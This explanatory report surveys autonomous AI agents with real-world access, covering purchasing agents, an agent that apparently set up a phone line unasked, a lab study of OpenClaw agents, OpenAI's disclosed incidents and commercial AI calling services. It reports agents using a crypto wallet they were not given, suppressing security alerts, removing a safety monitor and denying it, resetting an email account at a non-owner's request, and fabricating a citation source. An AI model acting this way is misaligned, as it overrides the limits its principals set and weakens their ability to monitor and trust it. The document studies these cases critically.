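Agents that overuse a company card buy things nobody needs. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. Mona, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display such purchases. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken in about $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

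Hiring went more smoothly. When the café needed a barista, the agent posted listings, read CVs, held phone interviews and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026).

### A phone number obtained overnight

In January 2026, Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company called Creator Buddy, reported that his agent had phoned him one morning without being asked. The agent, Henry, ran on the software now called OpenClaw. According to NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, Finn wrote that Henry had obtained a phone number overnight from Twilio, which sells phone services to programmers, then connected it to OpenAI's voice software and waited for him to wake up. "He now won't stop calling me," Finn added. He posted a video in which he talks to Henry by phone and has it open YouTube on his computer.

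If the account is accurate and complete, this is the most striking case of an agent using a phone, because Henry didn't start with one. But the video shows only that the calls worked once everything was set up, not how the setup came about. Finn's company also benefits from attention to AI.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The public has none of these for Henry. Nobody outside knows which model Henry used or what its stored instructions contained. Nor do they know whether Finn had written, days earlier, that he would like to be able to talk to Henry, or whether a Twilio account already existed or had a card attached.

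The waiting is the easiest part to explain, because OpenClaw can start its model at a set time. An agent that scheduled a call for eight o'clock would seem to its owner to have waited for him to get up. A timer could also explain the repeated calls.

One reader of Finn's post replied that this was "automation + permissions + persistence" and that the agency was "still entirely human-defined". The first part is very likely correct, since something started Henry's runs during the night and Finn must have given it enough access to sign up for a service and link it to another. The second part goes too far, because the reader had seen no more of Henry's instructions than anyone else, and permission to do many things doesn't determine which one an agent does. If Finn had asked only for something useful by morning, the model chose to call him from among hundreds of options. If he had asked for a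 way to talk by phone, Henry was carrying out his request.

### Agents that waited to be told

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study that began within weeks of Finn's post, used the same software and found much less initiative. It ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated machine, an email account, a chat channel and almost unrestricted control of its files and commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks.

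In the first task, which was harmless, the agents received the names of people in the laboratory and had to find their addresses and send a greeting. When an agent couldn't find the right address, the researchers redirected it. Later, they told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. Nobody had specified when a message counted as dealt with. After several days of revisions, a rule to answer only unread emails solved the problem.

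Shapira and colleagues expected the agents to use OpenClaw's timers to keep working towards their goals, for example by leaving themselves a list of next steps, but the agents rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, and one agent, Ash, did so even after being told to act independently. The cause may be partly technical, since scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update on 10 February. But throughout the study, the agents seldom scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to.

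Even opening the email accounts took a lot of human help. That makes it somewhat harder to believe that Henry got a working phone number in one night with no preparation by its owner, though Twilio, unlike the email provider's sign-up page, is built for programs to use.

#### A secret and a broken mailbox

The researchers then tried to make the agents fail. In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then reset its email program and lost access to its own mailbox, but it did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

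Taking away a tool evidently doesn't always make an agent safer. If Ash had been able to delete a single message, it would probably have done only that. It also paused twice for approval before a destructive step, much as developers would want, but it asked the wrong person, because the mailbox belonged to the owner, who didn't know what was happening.

Shapira and colleagues report at least ten serious security breaches. They invited people to break the agents and, against OpenClaw's advice, let strangers message the agents directly. They say they aimed to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and they did not try to estimate how often the failures happen.

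### Permission found in routine instructions

OpenAI has published reports of its own agents' misconduct since July 2026. By 16 October, it had published 19, most of them about events in May or June that it discovered or disclosed only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In one reported incident, during a test in June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish its task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then argued that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. A list of the tools the model was given would not have shown that it could make payments.

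In another case, a user asked for the names of large lakes. The agent worked out the right answer with a Python program, but its instructions called for a web citation so, without asking, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI published this report and five others in September. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* says that all six came from training or evaluation, so the user was probably not a customer.

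Two cases from October are more relevant to instructions about messages. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while doing other work, and that one of them later denied it. The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes both cases. The first agent had been told not to send Slack messages, and it suppressed automatic alerts to the security team because it concluded that the instruction covered them too. The second removed a safety monitor while copying an existing piece of code. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

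The first agent read its instruction much more broadly than anyone intended, though its reading had some basis because an alert is a kind of message. The agents in AI Village read their limit too narrowly when they took a ban on unsolicited email as still allowing them to use GitHub. In both cases, a person wrote the limit and the model determined how far it reached. A booking model told "don't contact the restaurant again" could also ignore the restaurant's call to say that the kitchen is closed.

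OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the October cases. The agents' written reasoning doesn't provide one either, because a model can justify a decision that its written reasoning didn't produce, as Esakkiraja and colleagues showed by steering models.

### How cases reach the public

OpenAI prioritizes reports that show new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour or findings that challenge its assumptions. This is a sensible way to help other developers, but the list could omit familiar failures that happen every day and include ones that happened only once.

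Companies also differ in how much they publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) includes 24 incidents that METR collected from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show how often each company's agents misbehave, because Anthropic had described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, and a company that published nothing would have no incidents in the count. METR adds that many of the public descriptions contain very little information, which makes the incidents hard to grade.

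Reports from private owners are probably even more skewed toward agents that acted. Finn had a story because Henry phoned him, whereas an owner whose agent had the same access and did nothing all night had no reason to post about it, and no journalist would have called. The trials that kept full records include inactive agents. For example, o3 sent no emails while the Claude agents attempted hundreds, and the OpenClaw agents seldom scheduled anything for themselves.

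A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. The email to Rob Pike, for example, refutes the claim that agents write to strangers only when a person has picked the recipient. But even a long list of such cases can't show what share of agents would do the same, because it omits the agents that didn't use the email account or phone they were given.

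## Products that let an AI make phone calls

In January 2026, an agent with a phone number was unusual enough for Alex Finn's story about Henry to make the news. By November, several companies were selling the same ability to the public. Meta lets paying users of Muse, its personal agent, have it call businesses in the United States. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, can also make calls, and Google has several calling features. Smaller firms sell add-ons that connect assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to the phone network.

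The makers' documentation doesn't report how often an agent with a phone chooses to use it. It does describe which decisions about a call a person controls and which are left to the model or the surrounding software.

### The main services

Muse launched in September 2026, and Meta opened its calling feature to all paying US users on 12 November. According to Meta (2026), Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". A separate program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, and that users can limit a permission to one task or period of time. Meta's launch statement doesn't mention phone calls, so it leaves open whether they count as sensitive.

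Grok Bot has a much more explicit contract. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* makes the customer the "caller of record" and forbids marketing, mass calls, impersonation and calls to emergency services. Every call includes a notice that it comes from a virtual assistant, which customers may not remove. Customers may call only people who have agreed to hear from them. Read literally, this rules out phoning a restaurant for the first time, unless publishing its number counts as agreeing to such calls. The contract also treats customers as having authorised whatever Grok Bot "initiates autonomously" within the permissions they gave it, so a customer can be responsible for a call they never asked for.

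Google gives its AI caller the least freedom. It calls businesses to book appointments, ask about restaurant waiting times, and check prices and availability. For a booking, the user supplies details such as the time and party size, and Google confirms them before it calls. The service covers the United States except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google also calls businesses without a customer's request to update its own listings, for example their opening hours. Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure* describes a different feature, which only waits on hold after the user has placed a call. The user does the talking, so the software can't agree to anything.

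Two of the add-ons limit calls in different ways. CALL-E, which AI Rudder (2026) launched in November for agents including ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw, places a call only after the user has approved the exact plan for it. DialMCP, which Gamut (2026) launched in July, connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The agent supplies a phone number and an objective, and DialMCP holds the conversation. Gamut's announcement describes no approval step, but DialMCP allows only one call at a time, three an hour, ten a day and two a day to any one number. It also blocks calls to emergency services and premium-rate lines.

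| Service | Who starts a call | Whom it may ring | Does it disclose that it is an AI? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | The user asks; approval before dialling undocumented | US businesses | Undocumented, and reports conflict | Transcript and summary |
| Grok Bot | The user, or the bot within its permissions | US numbers, if the person has agreed | Yes, as a "virtual assistant" | Live transcript and summary |
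| Google's automated calls | The user, or Google for its listings | US businesses outside five states | Not covered in its help page for businesses | For price enquiries, an email or text |
| CALL-E | The user approves each plan | No geographic limit stated | Yes by default, but the user can change the wording | What was agreed, with supporting lines from the call |
| DialMCP | The agent, on the user's request | US and Canadian numbers that are not blocked | Yes, and the user can't remove it | Transcript, recording and list of commitments |

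The least documented aspect of these products is what an agent may agree to. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate for its users but publishes no limit on the terms it may accept by phone. Grok Bot's contract makes customers responsible for arranging human review before legal commitments, which leaves them to set the limit. DialMCP lists the agent's commitments only after the agent has made them.

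Other add-ons can give an agent a phone line, which it then uses under the user's general settings. In *Meta Muse*, Bland, a company that sells AI calling, offers a prompt that tells Muse to get a phone number and call its owner to confirm that the number works. This is close to what Henry reportedly did overnight, but Bland's procedure requires a person to open a link, pay for a plan and approve the request.

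### One call through Muse

In October, Matt Schlicht, who works at Meta, had Muse phone a Volvo dealership to ask when it could next see his car. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* describes how such calls work. A user makes the request by text or voice. Muse then plans the call, which includes identifying the business, finding its number and choosing which details to pass on. It dials, listens for a recorded menu or a human greeting, works through the menu and waits on hold.

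Schlicht's agent waited about 15 minutes before it got an answer. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) notes that Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the call, but didn't explicitly say it was an AI. But the audio Schlicht posted was a recreation, and he has an interest in the product, so the audio is weak evidence of what the dealership heard. After a call, Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary.

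The model makes most of its choices before anyone answers the phone. If Muse finds the number of the wrong branch, the call can be useless even if everything else goes well. Meta's public description doesn't make clear whether the user sees the number before Muse calls it, or whether Muse could book an appointment when asked only to find out when one is free. In *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses*, da Costa found no published limit on the number of calls in each plan and no detailed policy on how Muse handles calls. Infobae had noted in September that similar details were missing about how Muse identifies itself and handles sensitive information.

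#### Human callers behind the agent

*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported in September that people in a call centre had been placing some of Muse's calls in Meta's internal tests. Meta switched this on for half of its employees, partly because businesses were rejecting AI callers, according to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*, which draws on Reuters. One employee who asked Muse to negotiate a cable bill found from the transcript that the human caller had made a racist reference.

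According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, some employees complained that Meta hadn't always told testers beforehand that a person would make their call. A vice president at Meta said that starting the test without clear notice "was a miss" and that the company had rolled the feature back for now. Meta had promised proper disclosures before any public release. When judging an agent by its results, a transcript of a successful call therefore doesn't prove that the model made it.

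### How often the calls work

The vice president also wrote that human callers had succeeded in 95% to 98% of calls in some tests, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI. If people can complete nearly all of these calls, and Meta gave the AI similar tasks, closed shops and unanswered phones explain few of the AI's failures. The rest would then have to come from how the AI handles the conversation or how the people it calls react to it.

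Invoca (2025), which sells software for tracking calls to businesses, published figures on Google's automated price enquiries from July to November 2025. Businesses left 26% of these calls unanswered, and 48% of the answered calls produced no price, so roughly 38% of calls ended with a price (0.74 × 0.52). Many pest control firms and plumbers told Google that they don't quote without visiting the house, so a human caller presumably wouldn't have got a price from them either. Invoca gives no rate for human callers, and it sells help to businesses with the problem it reports.

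Users' success stories show what these products can do, but not how often they do it. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) reports that Grok Bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone with Comcast and cut Peter Yang's internet bill from $84 to $45 a month. The bot turned down three attempts to sell him more services and paused for his approval before accepting the final terms.

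AI Rudder cites a benchmark result for one part of CALL-E, the model that detects interruptions. On that test, the model is among the least likely to mistake a passing "yeah" for an interruption. Such mistakes are a common cause of awkward calls, but a system that avoids them can still get the task wrong, for example by booking the wrong day.

There is even less evidence on what people are willing to delegate. Forkast (2026) reports that 75% of users are uncomfortable with agents handling their money, but doesn't name the survey. Respondents weren't asked about phone calls, so the figure is at most evidence that users would be more reluctant to let an agent pay a deposit than to let it ask a restaurant about a table.

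### Why people hang up

One Meta employee said his insurance company "keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". In the Volvo recreation, however, Muse didn't say it was an AI. Its introduction may vary, or the insurer's staff may have recognised the voice as artificial. A representative also refused to cancel a subscription for Grok Bot because it was an AI.

Makers therefore have a commercial reason to make disclosure less noticeable. DialMCP's policy is nevertheless for the agent to apologise and end the call if somebody objects to talking to an AI or to the recording. In contrast, Dial Bot, a free add-on for Grok Bot, can use a copy of the user's own voice, made from ten seconds of audio, and plays faint office noise during the call, according to Melamorsicata's *Dial Bot per Grok Bot* (2026). The default settings the article lists don't include a statement that the caller is an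 AI. A receptionist could easily think the user was calling.

Some people hang up before they hear any voice. Melamorsicata found that Dial Bot works badly in Italy because it calls from American or British numbers, which many Italians take for spam. Calling from the user's own number should help, and it also lets the business call a person back. DialMCP uses the user's own number, and ETV Bharat's *Grok Bot Receives New Features, Including The Ability To Make Phone Calls* (2026) reports that Grok Bot gained the same option on 4 December.

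The person who answers has good reasons to be wary even of an honest caller. A user who asks an agent to get prices from six plumbers spends a minute typing, while six people stop work to answer and at most one gets the job. Waiting on hold used to discourage people from calling over small sums, but an agent can do the waiting for them. One Grok Bot user reportedly recovered a $100 gift card after a 51-minute call to Verizon, which few people would have thought worth the time.

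Businesses can refuse some of these calls in advance. Google lets them opt out during a call or in their settings, and DialMCP keeps a permanent list of numbers that no user's agent may call. Grok Bot's contract says only that the company "may honor opt-out requests". Grok Bot's customers also agree to receive calls from other customers' bots.

### Three ways to limit calls

#### Instructions to the model

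The simplest way to limit calls is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bryan, in *PhoneZero Operator*, a third-party calling add-on for Grok Bot, instructs the model to plan first and "wait for an explicit yes". The add-on's description mentions no software that blocks the call until the user agrees, so a model that writes the call early could make the phone ring despite what looks to the user like an approval step. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety reminder reduced forbidden calls but did not eliminate them.

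Instructions take hardly any of the user's time, but they can prevent useful calls if the model reads them too broadly. The user may never learn about a call the model decided not to make.

#### Approval of each call

CALL-E puts the approval step in the product, so the decision no longer depends on the model's obedience. The user pays for this in reading time. Let t be the time it takes to check a plan, p the chance that the plan is bad, d the chance that the user notices, and L the time it takes to put a bad call right. Checking saves time on average only if

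p · d · L > t

Suppose that checking a plan takes the user 20 seconds, one plan in 50 is bad, and the user notices half of the bad ones. Checking then saves time overall only if L, the time the user loses to a bad call, exceeds about 33 minutes. A call to ask when a shop closes is very unlikely to lose the user that much time, but one that cancels the wrong flight easily could. This calculation leaves out the time of the person who answers the call, and including it would justify somewhat more checking.

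The chance d also falls as the number of prompts grows, as it did in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this problem in mind, so Muse is meant to request approval for sensitive actions but go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Bland warns that a permission in Muse can persist for future actions, and that users who want to confirm every call have to set this themselves. For example, a permission given in October to call one restaurant may cover a call to a different restaurant in December.

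Waiting for approval can also make the call too late to be useful. If a restaurant takes bookings from five o'clock and the user is in a meeting until seven, the tables may be gone before the user approves the plan. A plan also covers only what the user could foresee. If eight o'clock is full, an agent that may ask only for eight has to hang up and come back with a new plan. Grok Bot handles this by asking the user during the call. If the business wants information the bot doesn't have, a box appears in the chat and the bot passes on the user's answer. This works only if the user stays near the phone, perhaps for 25 minutes, so the agent saves less time than it was supposed to.

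#### Limits in software

DialMCP's limits work without the user's attention and don't depend on the model. Suppose a timer starts an agent every half hour, and a fault makes it phone somebody on every run. Without the daily cap, it would make about 26 calls between 8 am and 9 pm, the hours when DialMCP permits calls. The cap stops it at ten, or at two if it keeps calling the same number.

The same caps apply to useful calls. A user who wants quotes from twelve builders will wait at least three hours for the tenth call to start and until the next day for the last two. If a restaurant's line is busy twice, and failed attempts count towards the limit, the agent can't try again that day. By contrast, Base44's Superagent can retry unanswered calls on a schedule, according to TechRadar's *‘Hi, it’s AI speaking’*. This helps users who need an answer but is worse for businesses that are too busy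 to pick up.

A cap also restricts good and bad calls alike. A call to the wrong restaurant passes every check that DialMCP lists, as long as the number isn't blocked and it is daytime there.

Software can count calls and read a clock exactly, but some of DialMCP's other rules depend on what people say. Recognising that a receptionist's "we don't really do this" is an objection takes interpretation, so the rule about objections probably relies on a model. According to DialMCP, AI disclosure is enforced in the calling system and "not left to the model's discretion", with a check after every call. A fixed opening line is easy to enforce, and SignalWire, which sells phone services to developers, recommends making disclosure the guaranteed first step of a call. A check after the call can find a missing disclosure, but too late to inform the person during the call.

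Limits in software are also the only one of the three that protects other people from the user, since a fraudster would write the instructions and approve every plan. CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about security flaws, describes how an attacker could use a service called Retell AI to place large numbers of fraudulent calls. It advises developers to restrict what such agents can do and to add human approval, but approval helps here only if it comes from someone other than the user.

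Neither AI Rudder nor Gamut reports how often its controls stop a bad call. A service could combine these controls by letting the AI call without approval to ask about opening hours, requiring approval for anything that costs money, and setting a daily cap on both kinds of call.

### Who answers for the call

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. AI Rudder lists consent and caller identification among the resulting duties. The Act's main bans on such calls protect mobile phones and home lines, so they mostly don't cover a call to a restaurant's landline. If the call is to a plumber who advertises a mobile number, the bans apply, and the dispute would be over whether the plumber consented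 by advertising it. People who receive an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the rule.

The FCC's 2024 ruling has carried less weight since *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A judge may now decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial", though it seems very unlikely that one would decide it isn't.

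In the Volvo recreation, Muse identified the caller but did not disclose that an AI was speaking. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026. Because the duty falls on the provider, CALL-E's editable introduction could cause its provider legal trouble in Europe if users can edit out the words "voice agent". AI Rudder mentions a check against impersonating the FBI or 911, but not one that prevents users from removing the disclosure.

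Makers use their contracts to try to shift responsibility to the user. Grok Bot's contract makes the customer responsible for all of the bot's actions, intended or not, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. It describes approval controls as "aids only", and customers must cover the provider's costs if somebody sues over their calls. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) points out that such terms don't settle every question of liability. The receptionist who received an abusive call never signed them and could still sue the company, though the contract would then affect who ends up paying.

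Hembree also imagines a bot told to negotiate an internet bill that accepts a two-year contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The internet provider would argue that the customer gave the bot the job of negotiating, while the customer would argue that they asked only for a lower bill. Unlike a transcript of the call alone, a record of what the user approved, such as CALL-E's plan or the pause in Yang's call to Comcast, would help to decide between them.

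In the best-known related ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was based on negligent misstatement, not contract, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. But a user who refuses to pay the restaurant's $40 deposit because "the AI agreed to it, not me" would be making much the same argument the tribunal rejected.
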